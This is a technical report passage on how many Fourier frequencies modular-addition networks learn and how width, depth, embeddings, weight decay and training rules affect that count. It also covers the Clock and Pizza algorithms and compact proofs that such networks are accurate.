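Only experiments that vary the modulus can show that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically with it. In a sweep with the modulus fixed at 91, the logarithm is a constant, and every possible count from 1 to 45 lies below some multiple of it.

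The sweep also starts above the widths at which a shortage of neurons would limit the number of frequencies. Even at eight neurons per frequency, 4.5 frequencies need only 36 neurons. K could still rise with m at smaller widths, such as the 24 neurons in the network of Pearce and colleagues.

### Cleaner neurons in wider layers

Some of the decline in K as width grows could come from the counting method, because weak power at second frequencies inflates K mostly in narrow networks.

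McCracken and colleagues measured how many frequencies networks use at modulus 59 with about 512, 2,048, 8,200 and 16,400 neurons. At each width, they trained 500 networks of each of three architectures: a plain network with an embedding, a transformer with ordinary attention, and a transformer with uniform attention weights. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) that the two kinds of transformer form equivalent representations.

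They kept only networks with essentially perfect accuracy and discarded neurons whose input never rose above 0.01. For each remaining neuron, they fitted either one sine wave or the sum of two sine waves of different frequencies to its input before the ReLU. As the networks got wider, one wave fitted better and adding a second improved the fit less. Extra width made individual neurons simpler without pushing the network towards using all the frequencies.

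A few neurons remain hard to classify. About a quarter of the runs at moduli 89 and 91 contained what McCracken and colleagues call fine-tuning neurons, which combine several multiples of one frequency. One network at modulus 91 had three ordinary groups of neurons, at frequencies 8, 25 and 35. Its fourth group consisted of four fine-tuning neurons with power at every multiple of 7 from 7 to 42, strongest at 42.

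Counting only dominant frequencies gives K = 4 for this network, while counting every frequency with noticeable power gives 8. Ablation suggests that only three matter much, because deleting all four fine-tuning neurons hardly changed the accuracy. All three values are far below 45, so the network doesn't use every frequency under any of these methods. But the choice of method could easily produce or hide a decline of one or two frequencies across the width sweep.

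### Why about ln p frequencies are enough

A theorem in the same paper explains how so few frequencies can suffice. It models the logits as a sum of K waves of equal strength. A candidate at distance d from the right answer scores

cos(2πk₁d/p) + cos(2πk₂d/p) + … + cos(2πk_K d/p)

where k₁ to k_K are the frequencies in use. The right answer scores K. The theorem estimates how many randomly chosen frequencies it takes for every wrong answer to trail by more than δK, where δ is a chosen fraction.

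A wrong answer comes close to K only if every product kd/p is near a whole number. Let x be the distance from kd/p to the nearest whole number. For small x, the wave falls short of 1 by about 2π²x², so the wrong answer trails by about 2π² times the sum of the K squared distances. If these distances are the coordinates of a point in K dimensions, the wrong answer is too close when the point lies within

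√(δK/(2π²))

of the origin. The points that are too close fill a K-dimensional ball.

With random frequencies, the point for a given d can fall anywhere in a cube of side 1, so the chance that it lands in the ball equals the ball's volume. Distances d and −d have the same score, which leaves about p/2 separate cases. Adding their chances gives an upper limit on the probability that at least one wrong answer is too close:

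(p/2) · (δK/(2π))^(K/2) / Γ(K/2 + 1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Each added frequency shrinks the ball's volume by a roughly constant factor, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to p. A few more frequencies can therefore make up for a much larger modulus. Solving for K, with ρ as the desired chance of success, gives approximately

K > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

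McCracken and colleagues illustrate the formula with δ = π/e³, about 0.156, and ρ = 1/2. The denominator is then 2 and the second term in the numerator is zero, so the condition becomes K > ln p. For p = 113, ln p is about 4.7, so the smallest K that meets the condition is five. With five frequencies, the right answer scores 5, and there is an estimated 50% chance that every wrong answer scores below about 4.22.

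Other constants give different numbers, as this table shows (this report's own calculation from the formula).

| Required gap (δ) | Chance of success (ρ) | Frequencies needed at p = 113 | Frequencies needed at p = 4,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | 50% | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.156 | 90% | 6.3 | 10.1 |
| 0.30 | 50% | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| 0.48 | 50% | 10.8 | 19.4 |

The close match between ln p and the counts in trained networks therefore depends partly on the choice of constants, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which values suit real networks. The gap of 0.48 in the last row is what the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' transformer would give if they had equal strength. Under the formula, a 50% chance of reaching that gap requires 11 random frequencies, so the transformer's five are better placed than the formula requires.

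### Approximations in the proof

The proof is partly heuristic. It assumes that all frequencies have equal strength and that the unwanted waves cancel. Its squared-distance formula overstates how far a wrong answer scores below the correct one, which makes the estimate too optimistic. It also approximates the gamma function with a simplified version of Stirling's formula, which makes the estimate too pessimistic and is the larger error at small K. With the exact gamma function and cosines, the same argument gives at least about a 70% chance of success with four random frequencies at p = 113, and about 90% with five (this report's own calculation).

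The frequencies in a trained network are not independent of one another, although the theorem assumes they are. Across the 100,000 seeds at modulus 91, networks that had frequency 2 were less likely to have frequency 1 or 4 as well. A frequency and its double work poorly together because they tend to give high scores to the same wrong answers. At p = 113, for instance, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998 on a wave of frequency 1 and 0.994 on a wave of frequency 2. A network that avoids such pairs may need fewer frequencies than one whose frequencies are chosen at random.

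The number of frequencies, K, must grow with p if the gap is to remain the same fraction of K, however well a network chooses its frequencies. A counting argument, again this report's own, shows why. For each distance d, take the fractional parts of the K products kd/p, and divide the range of each into N equal parts, which makes N^K boxes. If there are fewer boxes than the p possible distances, two distances must share a box. The difference between them is a distance at which every wave is within 1/N of a turn from its peak, so a wrong answer there scores at most 2π²K/N² below the correct one.

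With K fixed, N can grow roughly as the Kth root of p, and the gap shrinks towards zero. To prevent this, K must grow at least in proportion to ln p, and the theorem shows that growth in proportion to ln p is enough. Neither result shows that training keeps the gap at a fixed fraction, and a network can answer every pair correctly with a much smaller gap.

### Two theorems about different margins

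The logarithmic theorem does not contradict the max-margin theorem, in which the best wide network uses every frequency, because the two results compare networks in different ways. Morwani and colleagues hold the total size of the weights fixed. McCracken and colleagues give every wave a strength of 1, so adding waves makes the logits larger. They prove as a corollary that the margin grows with ln p when K does, but part of that growth comes from adding more waves.

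One can compare both results on the same scale for squaring networks whose unwanted waves cancel and whose frequencies have equal shares of the weights. At p = 113, a gap of 0.156 per wave is about 15% of the largest possible normalised margin, γ*. The transformer's five frequencies would reach about 48% of γ*, and all 56 would reach 100%. The theorems are compatible because five frequencies can be enough even if they are not the best choice.

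McCracken and colleagues found that the average margin in trained networks rose with K, starting from 2.82 with a single frequency. They did not normalise these margins either, so larger weights could account for some of the rise.

The theorem also applies to one-hot networks, because it concerns the sum of waves regardless of how a network produces it. A one-hot network could also succeed with five frequencies, yet wide ones learn nearly all of them. The theorem therefore explains why networks with embeddings can succeed with a few frequencies, but not why training leads them to use so few.

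### How the count grows with the modulus

In experiments by McCracken and colleagues, the average number of frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus in plain networks with embeddings and in both kinds of transformer, with little variation between seeds. They trained the plain networks at 21 moduli from 3 to 4,999, always with eight times as many neurons as the modulus. They trained the transformers at moduli up to 4,013, with an embedding size equal to the smallest power of 2 above the modulus.

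In the plain networks, the number of neurons grew with the modulus p, from 472 at p = 59 to 39,992 at p = 4,999. This is about an 85-fold increase, while ln p only roughly doubled, from 4.1 to 8.5. At the largest modulus, 2,499 frequencies are available. Every network in the series had more than the 4(p − 1) neurons that the max-margin theorem requires, so the networks were wide enough for full coverage to appear if width alone pushed them towards it.

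The exact growth rate is less certain, because the training settings changed along with the modulus. In the plain networks, weight decay fell from 0.001 at modulus 59 to 0.0000005 at modulus 4,999, and the learning rate fell from 0.008 to 0.0001. Ding and colleagues found that stronger weight decay leaves fewer frequencies, so the weaker weight decay at larger moduli could have added frequencies there. With constant settings, K might grow even more slowly.

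Nanda and colleagues' transformers fit the same pattern over a much smaller range. They used about one more key frequency at modulus 109 than at modulus 53, while ln p rises by only 0.7 between the two.

### Fewer frequencies in deeper networks

Adding hidden layers to networks that already have an embedding slightly lowers the number of frequencies, K, even further. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four hidden layers over a wide range of learning rates and weight decays. K fell with depth in almost every combination of these settings.

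The deeper networks also had a lower loss and larger margins, even though using fewer frequencies would usually raise the loss and shrink the margins. McCracken and colleagues suggest that some neurons in later layers repeat the first layer's computation, which raises the correct answer's logit without adding a new frequency. They compare this repetition to an error-correcting code, which stores information redundantly so that small errors do no harm. They conjecture that each added layer reduces the loss by a further power of the modulus.

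This effect is much smaller than the drop when a one-hot network gains a second hidden layer. Redundant computation might explain the loss of one or two frequencies, but it is a less natural explanation for a fall from about 30 to a handful, especially since a trainable embedding causes a similar fall without adding a nonlinear layer that could repeat the computation.

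## What differs between few-frequency and all-frequency networks

Networks that use every frequency overlap in width with those that use a few. In the table below, networks that cover all or nearly all frequencies have 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, and the others have 24 to 1,024.

| Network | p | m | Input | Hidden layers | Loss and regulariser | Share of pairs | Counting method | K out of F |
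|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues, squaring | 71 | 500 | One-hot | 1, squaring | Cross-entropy, L2,3 penalty | 100% | Dominant frequency | 35 of 35 |
| Morwani and colleagues, ReLU | 71 | 500 | One-hot | 1, ReLU | Cross-entropy, L2 penalty | 100% | Dominant frequency | 35 of 35 |
| He and colleagues | 23 | 512 | One-hot | 1, ReLU | Cross-entropy, none | 100% | Dominant frequency | 11 of 11 |
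| McCracken and colleagues, one-hot | 59 to 66 | 1,024 | One-hot | 1, ReLU | Weight decay 10⁻⁵ | 90% | Distinct frequencies among neurons | Nearly all of 29 to 33 |
| Mehendale and Chopra, one-hot | 97 | 128 | One-hot | 1 | Squared error | – | 99% of first-layer power | About 45 of 48 |
| Sager and colleagues, standard training | 31 | 256 per layer | One-hot | 2, ReLU | Cross-entropy, weight decay 10⁻³ | 60% | Ablation | 6.7 of 15 (mean) |
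| McCracken and colleagues, deeper | 59 to 66 | 1,024 per layer | One-hot | 2 to 4, ReLU | Weight decay 10⁻⁵ | 90% | Distinct frequencies among neurons | A handful |
| McCracken and colleagues, embedding | 59 to 66 | 1,024 | Trainable embedding | 1, ReLU | Weight decay 10⁻⁵ | 90% | Distinct frequencies among neurons | A handful |
| Pearce and colleagues | 67 | 24 | Trainable embedding | 1, ReLU | Weight decay | – | Dominant frequency | 4 of 33 |
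| Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 512 | Trainable embedding | 1, ReLU, after attention | Cross-entropy, weight decay 1 | 30% | Ablation | 5 of 56 |

Every network that covers all or nearly all frequencies has one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer. The others all have a trainable embedding or more hidden layers. Most rows differ in several other ways too, so the pattern across papers is weak evidence by itself that input type or depth causes the difference. The three rows from McCracken and colleagues are the strongest evidence, because they have the same width, data share and weight decay.

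The network of Sager and colleagues is a borderline case. It needs almost half of the available frequencies, but modulus 31 has only 15, so even a small K is a large fraction of them.

### Five frequencies above the theorem's width

For p = 113, the max-margin theorem requires 4 × 112 = 448 neurons. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues has 512 neurons but uses only five frequencies instead of all 56. The theorem does not cover networks that have an embedding, attention or ReLU neurons, or that are trained with ordinary weight decay or on only 30% of the pairs, so this result does not contradict it.

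Some of these differences are unlikely to explain the gap. The ReLU network of Morwani and colleagues also breaks the theorem's assumptions about activation and penalty, yet it uses all 35 frequencies. Training on fewer pairs is also a poor explanation, since Nanda and colleagues still found only two to five key frequencies when they trained on 40% to 90% of the pairs. The remaining differences are the embedding and the attention. The embedding alone is enough to reduce K in the networks of McCracken and colleagues, which have no attention.

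### What weight decay charges for extra frequencies

One possible explanation, which is this report's own inference, is that weight decay penalizes extra frequencies in some networks but not in others. The penalty depends on how the output scales with the weights. Let ν be the exponent for which multiplying every weight by t multiplies the output by t^ν. For a one-hot ReLU network with one hidden layer, ν is 2, because each path to the output passes through one input weight and one output weight. An embedding or a second hidden layer adds a third weight to each path and raises ν to 3.

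Suppose a network needs waves whose amplitudes add up to a fixed total, and it divides that total equally among K frequencies, each with its own weights. Each frequency then supplies 1/K of the amplitude. Its weights can be smaller by a factor of K^(1/ν), and their squared size by a factor of K^(2/ν). With K such sets of weights, the total squared size changes by a factor of

K · K^(−2/ν) = K^(1 − 2/ν)

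For ν = 2 this factor is 1, so using more frequencies requires no extra squared weight. For ν = 3 it is K^(1/3). Splitting one wave into two equal waves then requires 26% more squared weight, because each new wave requires 63% as much as the original.

More frequencies also help by widening the gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. The two effects can be compared by holding the total squared weight fixed, which makes the total amplitude proportional to K^(1 − ν/2). The right answer's lead is this amplitude times the gap for the averaged wave. If the frequencies have equal strength, that gap at p = 113 is 0.48 for the transformer's five frequencies and 1.01 for all 56.

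| Power ν | Kind of ReLU network | Squared weight for 5 frequencies, relative to 1 | Squared weight for 56 frequencies, relative to 1 | Lead with 56 frequencies, relative to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One-hot, one hidden layer | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | With an embedding or a second hidden layer | 1.7 | 3.8 | 0.63 |
| 4 | With an embedding and a second hidden layer | 2.2 | 7.5 | 0.19 |

Using every frequency doubles the lead when ν = 2, but when ν = 3, the five frequencies give a larger lead than all 56 for the same squared weight. No set of more than 22 equally strong frequencies can match those five at ν = 3, because the gap for the averaged wave cannot exceed 113/112.

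By this argument, a network should use few frequencies only when the modulus is also large enough for a small set of them to separate the answers well. At p = 7 and ν = 3, the leads for one, two and three frequencies are in the ratio 0.38 to 0.57 to 0.67, so using all three is still best.

In a ReLU network with an embedding, all neurons of one frequency read from the same circle in the embedding. A wave of a given amplitude takes the same total squared weight whether ten neurons produce it or a hundred. By this argument, the number of frequencies K should not rise with the width m once a layer has enough neurons. McCracken and colleagues saw no rise between 128 and about 8,200 neurons.

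### How well the argument fits

The argument agrees with every row of the table to which it applies. With ordinary weight decay, networks with ν = 2 use nearly every frequency, and those with ν = 3 or more use fewer. The squaring network of Morwani and colleagues has ν = 3 and uses every frequency, but its L2,3 penalty cubes each neuron's length instead of squaring it, so extra frequencies again add no penalty. The network of He and colleagues had no weight decay, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it. The argument also doesn't directly apply to the one-hot network of Mehendale and Chopra, where squared error rewards every frequency anyway.

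Two findings outside the table also fit the prediction. The 24-neuron network of Pearce and colleagues generalised only after they wrote at least one of its weight matrices as a product of two matrices, which raises ν from 2 to 3 and favours solutions with few frequencies more strongly. McCracken and colleagues found that K fell slightly, the predicted direction, when they added hidden layers to networks with embeddings.

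The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the argument came after the results and most of the networks differ in only one relevant way. The argument also applies only loosely to transformers, because their skip connections and attention weights mean that no single ν describes them. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, their transformers still used only five to nine of 56 frequencies, so an explicit penalty on the weights can't be the reason there. Gradient descent can favour small weights without a penalty, but the results that Morwani and colleagues cite for this apply only once the loss is low.

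Training dynamics could also explain the difference. In a one-hot network with a single hidden layer, each neuron settles on a frequency that its own starting weights favour. With an embedding, all neurons get larger gradients at the frequencies that are strong in the shared table, so they are likely to settle on the same few. The first hidden layer of a deeper one-hot network could have the same effect on the second. This explanation, which is also this report's inference, does not depend on weight decay. It is consistent with Ding and colleagues, who found that frequencies with a strong signal in the initial embedding were more likely to survive. Both mechanisms may operate at once.

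### Squaring networks under ordinary weight decay

A one-hot squaring network with ordinary weight decay could separate the two explanations. Its output scales with the cube of its weights, so the weight-decay explanation predicts few frequencies at a large modulus. But its neurons share no embedding, so the dynamical explanation predicts that they will spread over all frequencies. If a wide network of this kind, trained for a long time on cross-entropy, kept every frequency at about equal strength, the weight-decay explanation would be wrong, or at least the effect it describes would be too weak to matter in practice.

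Existing experiments come close to this test but don't settle it. Morwani and colleagues paired squaring with the L2,3 penalty and ReLU with the L2 penalty, but not squaring with L2. Gromov trained squaring networks with AdamW, which includes weight decay, but used squared error as the loss. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, weight decay shrank most neurons of one-hot networks towards zero. Penalizing every extra neuron would have the same effect in a squaring network, but we can't tell from the shrinkage alone how many frequencies the surviving neurons cover.

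Such a test would need ablation, or a count weighted by each neuron's size, because a dominant-frequency count would include the shrunken neurons.

The proof of the max-margin theorem already contains part of the argument that using more frequencies lowers the average gap. In the proof, the limit on the average gap is proportional to the sum of the neurons' cubed lengths. If n squaring neurons have equal length and their squared lengths sum to 1, each has length 1/√n, so the sum of the cubes is also 1/√n. This sum is 0.41 for six neurons, which are enough for one frequency, and 0.055 for the 336 neurons that all 56 frequencies need at p = 113. With six neurons for each of K frequencies, the average gap falls as 1/√K, as in the calculation above.

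The L2,3 norm removes this dependence, and Morwani and colleagues do not work out which frequencies would remain under L2. They suggest that their results may carry over to other architectures and norms, and their ReLU experiment with the L2 penalty supports this. By the cost argument, however, the results should not carry over to squaring networks under L2 at large moduli.

Morwani and colleagues also cite a 2018 result by Gunasekar and colleagues about two-layer linear convolutional networks, which have ν = 2. Under certain assumptions, gradient descent on these networks finds the largest margin relative to the L1 norm of the predictor's Fourier transform, which is the sum of the sizes of its Fourier coefficients. Dividing a fixed total among more frequencies leaves that sum unchanged, which matches the factor of 1 that the formula gives for ν = 2. However, these networks cannot perform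 modular addition because they are linear.

### Attention and the choice of optimiser

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* suggests that attention itself promotes sparsity. The top five frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's power in its transformer, but only about 75% in its two networks without attention.

The transformer and the networks without attention also differ in optimiser and weight decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* trains the transformer with AdamW and the others with stochastic gradient descent. For each architecture, it uses the weight decay that made the network grok fastest, which was 5 for the transformer and 0.001 for the networks without attention. These values are not directly comparable because the optimisers apply weight decay differently, but the regularisation could still account for some of the difference in how many frequencies the networks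 use.

The lower share also doesn't mean the networks without attention need more frequencies. If the remaining quarter of their power were spread evenly over the other 43 frequencies, each would hold about 0.6%, while the top five average 15% each (this report's arithmetic). Only ablation could show whether any of the weaker frequencies matter.

The two networks without attention have different activation functions but share two of their top five frequencies, 6 and 21. The paper takes this as a sign of a common solution. The overlap could also be chance, since two random sets of five frequencies out of 48 would share at least two about 8% of the time. Both runs also used seed 0, and if that gave them the same initial embedding, the starting weights could have favoured the same frequencies.

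### A different learning rule, and more frequencies

Sager and colleagues changed how networks learn while keeping the architecture fixed. To measure K, they kept only the strongest frequencies in the input weights and counted how many it took to recover 95% of the network's test accuracy. Networks trained with standard backpropagation and the Adam optimiser needed 6.7 frequencies on average, compared with 9.3 for networks trained with deep feedback control, where a controller pushes the output towards its target during training and each layer learns from the change in its activity.

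Deep feedback control differs from standard training in many ways, so Sager and colleagues also made a narrower change. They rescaled the first-layer neurons' gradients to be equal in size, without changing their directions. The data, initial weights, loss and optimiser were the same. The table gives the test accuracy when only the strongest frequencies remain, averaged over five seeds.

| Frequencies kept | Standard training | Equalised gradients |
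|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 14% |
| 4 | 57% | 42% |
| 6 | 86% | 69% |
| 8 | 97% | 86% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% |
| 12 | 100% | 96% |

With equalised gradients, the network needs eight frequencies to match the accuracy that standard training reaches with six. The strongest frequencies still matter most, since eight frequencies picked at random give only 64% accuracy.

The effect on neurons is much larger than the effect on frequencies. Sager and colleagues calculated an effective number of neurons from how evenly the outgoing weights are spread across the layer, and it rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256. The average share of a neuron's input power at its strongest frequency also rose, from 67% to 88%, even though the network depended on more frequencies.

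Further experiments trace the effect on neurons to weight decay. In the standard set-up, a neuron stays in use if its gradient is large compared with its weight decay. When Sager and colleagues rescaled only each neuron's weight decay, nearly the whole layer came into use, as it had with equalised gradients. When they rescaled gradients and weight decay together, keeping their ratio unchanged, the layer stayed as concentrated as before. The cost argument depends on weight decay having this kind of influence, but these experiments measured neurons, so they are not direct evidence about K.

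The same study shows that nominal width can overstate how many neurons a network effectively uses. Under standard training, a layer of 2,048 neurons had an effective number of only 332, compared with 2,046 when gradients were equalised. Making the layer eight times as wide under standard training only about doubled the effective number. The optimiser can therefore determine how much of any extra width a network uses, which is a separate question from how many frequencies those neurons represent.

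### Penalising Fourier coefficients directly

Sparsity can also be an explicit training goal. *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models* (Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, 2026) adds an L1 penalty on the Fourier coefficients of the embedding and output layers. An L1 penalty is proportional to the absolute value of each coefficient rather than its square, so its pull toward zero doesn't weaken as the coefficient shrinks, and it can drive the coefficient to zero. Ordinary weight decay on a single matrix has no such effect, because the total squared size is the same whether it is computed from the weights or from their Fourier coefficients.

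Dalal and colleagues report that the penalty bypasses grokking and makes training up to three times as fast. This suggests that a sparse spectrum helps a network find a general solution, rather than only resulting from long training. It also means that, at any width, K can depend on the choice of penalty.

The same paper trains single models on several operations. Addition and subtraction use the same Fourier spectrum. Addition and multiplication use different spectra that become entangled in the same embedding dimensions, making it harder to change one operation without disturbing the other. Applying the L1 penalty to groups of embedding dimensions separates the two spectra. The number of frequencies in an embedding can therefore also depend on what else the model has to compute.

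### The same number of frequencies, combined differently

Width can also affect how a network combines its frequencies, which is a separate matter from how many it has. In 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two algorithms that both start by placing numbers on circles. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of a and b by multiplication, as in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead and works out the answer from the position of their midpoint. Its logits for frequency k are

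|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the Clock's logit. The first factor is close to zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre and barely indicates a direction. Squaring networks with shared input weights have a similar first factor, but with a square instead of the absolute value.

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers with p = 59. One had ordinary attention and used the Clock algorithm, while the other gave every position the same constant attention and used the Pizza algorithm. Both relied mainly on three frequencies. Keeping only the three main circles in the embedding gave 100% accuracy for the Clock and 91.4% for the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes, along with the model's width, and found sharp transitions from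 one algorithm to the other.

The role of extra frequencies depends on the algorithm. With a single circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, so it needed other circles to cover those pairs. The Clock network did not have this problem. The Pizza network's embedding also contained three weaker circles, each at double the frequency of a main one. Two numbers on opposite sides of a main circle are close together on its double, but these extra circles reached only 16.7% accuracy by themselves. Counting frequencies from this network's embedding would give K = 6, while counting them from its answers would give about 3.

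The number of frequencies can also change while the algorithm stays the same. Zhong and colleagues measure how independent the correct answer's logit is of a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with standard backpropagation, equalised gradients and deep feedback control all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, so none of them had switched to the Pizza algorithm.

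## Whether the learned algorithm is sparse or human-readable

Researchers who call the learned algorithm sparse may mean that each neuron has a single frequency, or that the whole network uses only a few. Calling it human-readable means something different, that a person can state what the network computes and check the statement. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues fits all three descriptions fairly well, so they are easy to confuse.

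Networks that use every frequency show that sparsity and human-readability are different properties. Each neuron in the squaring network of Morwani and colleagues uses a single frequency, but the network as a whole uses all 35. Whether a person can read such a network depends on what counts as reading it.

### Four numbers per neuron

One measure of a network's readability is how many numbers are needed to describe it. For p = 113, the max-margin theorem requires 448 neurons. Each has 113 weights for a, 113 for b and 113 for the candidate answers, or 339 in total, so the network has 151,872 weights. If a neuron has a single frequency and its output phase is the sum of its input phases, four numbers determine all 339 weights: a scale, the frequency and the two input phases. McCracken and colleagues use the same four numbers to define a "simple neuron". Describing a network of 448 such neurons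 takes 448 × 4 = 1,792 numbers, about 85 times fewer than listing every weight (this report's own calculation).

The saving per neuron does not depend on K. Describing the 448 neurons takes 1,792 numbers whether they share five frequencies or cover all 56. Measured in bits, the description is about 3.5% longer with all 56 frequencies if the scale and phases take 32 bits each, because it takes 5.8 bits to pick one frequency out of 56 and 2.3 bits to pick one out of five.

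This calculation leaves out approximation error. Trained weights are not exact cosines, so recovering them exactly would take a small correction for each of the 151,872 weights. These corrections matter only if the network's performance depends on them, which McCracken and colleagues tested by replacing neurons with fitted waves. In plain networks with one to four hidden layers, replacing the neurons in every layer preserved 100% test accuracy under many training settings. In transformers, the neurons after the first layer needed more complicated formulas. Accuracy is a lenient test, though, because it can stay at 100% even if the correct answer's lead over the other answers shrinks.

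A network can also be uninformative even when each neuron has a short description. In the lookup table that Morwani and colleagues built, four numbers also describe each neuron: the positions of its three nonzero weights and a scale. At p = 113, the table needs 25,538 neurons and 102,152 numbers. It is easy to read, but it gives only the answer for each pair of inputs.

### What gets harder with 56 frequencies

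A person can inspect a network that uses five frequencies by drawing a circle for each one. If the network uses all 56 frequencies, there are 56 circles to inspect, and no short list of key frequencies describes what it learned.

The hidden layer's activity is also harder to compress when the network uses more frequencies. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the inputs to single-frequency neurons sharing a frequency vary in only four independent directions, however many neurons there are, or two if each neuron has equal phases for a and b. By this report's own arithmetic, five frequencies span at most 20 directions in a layer of 448 neurons, while all 56 can span 224. A network with few frequencies can therefore be compressed in this way as well as by describing each neuron with four numbers, but using all 56 frequencies removes most of this additional compression.

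Ablation also becomes less informative. In the ideal sum of 56 equal cosines, the right answer leads by 56.5, and removing any one frequency reduces the lead to 54.5, a loss of 3.5%. In the equal-strength version of the transformer's five-frequency sum, removing frequency 52 cuts the lead from 2.41 to 0.76 or less, a loss of at least 68% (this report's own calculation). Removing frequencies one at a time from the all-frequency network would show 56 equally small effects.

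This redundancy is also a problem for methods that look for the smallest part of a network that reproduces its behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops search algorithms with provable guarantees, including several forms of minimality, and tests them on vision models. In an ideal all-frequency network, the neurons of any one frequency are enough to rank the right answer first, so a search for the smallest accurate part could return any of the 56 frequency groups, and none of them would be a good guide to the rest of the network.

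Neurons at frequency k produce cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) in the same way for every k. McCracken and colleagues show this by reordering the numbers so that a wave of any frequency becomes a wave of frequency 1. For frequency 14 at p = 113, the new order is 0, 105, 97, 89 and so on, adding 105 each time and wrapping around at 113. This works because 14 × 105 is one more than a multiple of 113. After reordering, neurons of different frequencies have the same shape, so a person who understands one frequency can use a short program to analyze the other 55.

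The output of a network that uses every frequency may be easier to describe than that of a network that uses only some. He et al. claim a "full mechanistic interpretation" of their network with all 11 frequencies. Its idealised logits are all equal except for the peak at the right answer and the two half-height peaks. With five frequencies, the logits of the wrong answers vary irregularly, and finding the highest of them requires the list of frequencies and some calculation. Using every frequency therefore makes a network harder to study by experiment without making its algorithm harder to state.

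### Proofs as a test of understanding

A person can check a modular addition network at p = 113 by running all 12,769 input pairs, without understanding how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a more demanding check, which turns an explanation of the network into a proof that its accuracy is at least a certain value. A good explanation lets the proof skip calculations, so a shorter proof and a higher guaranteed accuracy indicate that the explanation captures more of how the network works.

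The experiments used 151 small transformers with attention but no hidden layer of neurons, trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The table shows four of the 102 proof strategies. Unexplained dimensions are the free parameters that remain if the explanation's assumptions about structure are correct.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
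|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Also group similar inputs and assume the worst case in each group | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Also use a cheap approximation of the attention weights | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 31.6% |

Shorter proofs relied on more understanding but gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same type that approximated the attention weights, the guarantees were stronger for networks whose weights fitted the approximation better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to assess both how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

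Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle is the small errors an explanation leaves over. A proof must cover the case where these errors combine in the worst possible way, and the worst-case error grows quickly from one part of the network to the next, even when the actual errors stay small. The 1,792-number description leaves out these errors.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the same standard to modular addition. It studied transformers with constant attention, p = 59 and 512 ReLU neurons. The main example used four frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22). Earlier explanations of such networks described what entered and left the hidden layer, but researchers had confirmed how the layer turned one into the other only by running every input.

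Yip and colleagues explain the hidden layer as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Within one frequency, the neurons' input phases φ lie around the whole circle, and each output phase is twice the input phase. Writing w for 2πk/p, the exact area under the relevant curve is

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. Its phase determines where on the curve to measure the height, and the size of its weights determines the width. With enough neurons, the total comes close to the exact area, which is the useful cosine. (The network also multiplies this by the Pizza algorithm's factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.) The integral is a continuous version of the majority vote that He and colleagues describe.

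Yip and colleagues use this explanation to compute an error bound quickly. They handle the linear half of ReLU separately. For the |x| half, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so each rectangle's error has a limit that depends only on the rectangle's width and position. Adding up these limits takes one pass through the neurons and covers every a, b and c at once, so the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A further term allows for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

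| Frequency | Actual relative error | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A bound below 1 means the error is smaller than the signal, so the explanation proves something about the network. But the bounds are more than ten times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute this gap to an incomplete understanding of the integration, since they could not efficiently account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles.

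The explanation fits some trained networks better than others. Of 151 networks trained with different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Those 100 networks had 358 frequency groups in total, and the measured errors were all below 0.1 in 295 of those groups.

For most neurons in the main example, one frequency explained more than 96% of the variance in the input. Yet the formula based on that frequency alone, which includes a factor of |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, explained only 86% of the variance in the logits, while the plain cosine without the factor explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weak second wave in each neuron, at twice the main frequency, which contributes most to the right answer when the factor is close to zero. A description with four numbers per neuron would leave this wave out.

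### Neurons per frequency and the strength of the proof

Yip and colleagues mostly studied networks with three to five key frequencies, so their results don't show whether the method works with full coverage. The bound gives some indication. With N neurons per frequency, equal weights and perfectly even phases, the relative bound is about 23/N (this report's own calculation), so it falls below 1 only when each frequency has at least 24 neurons.

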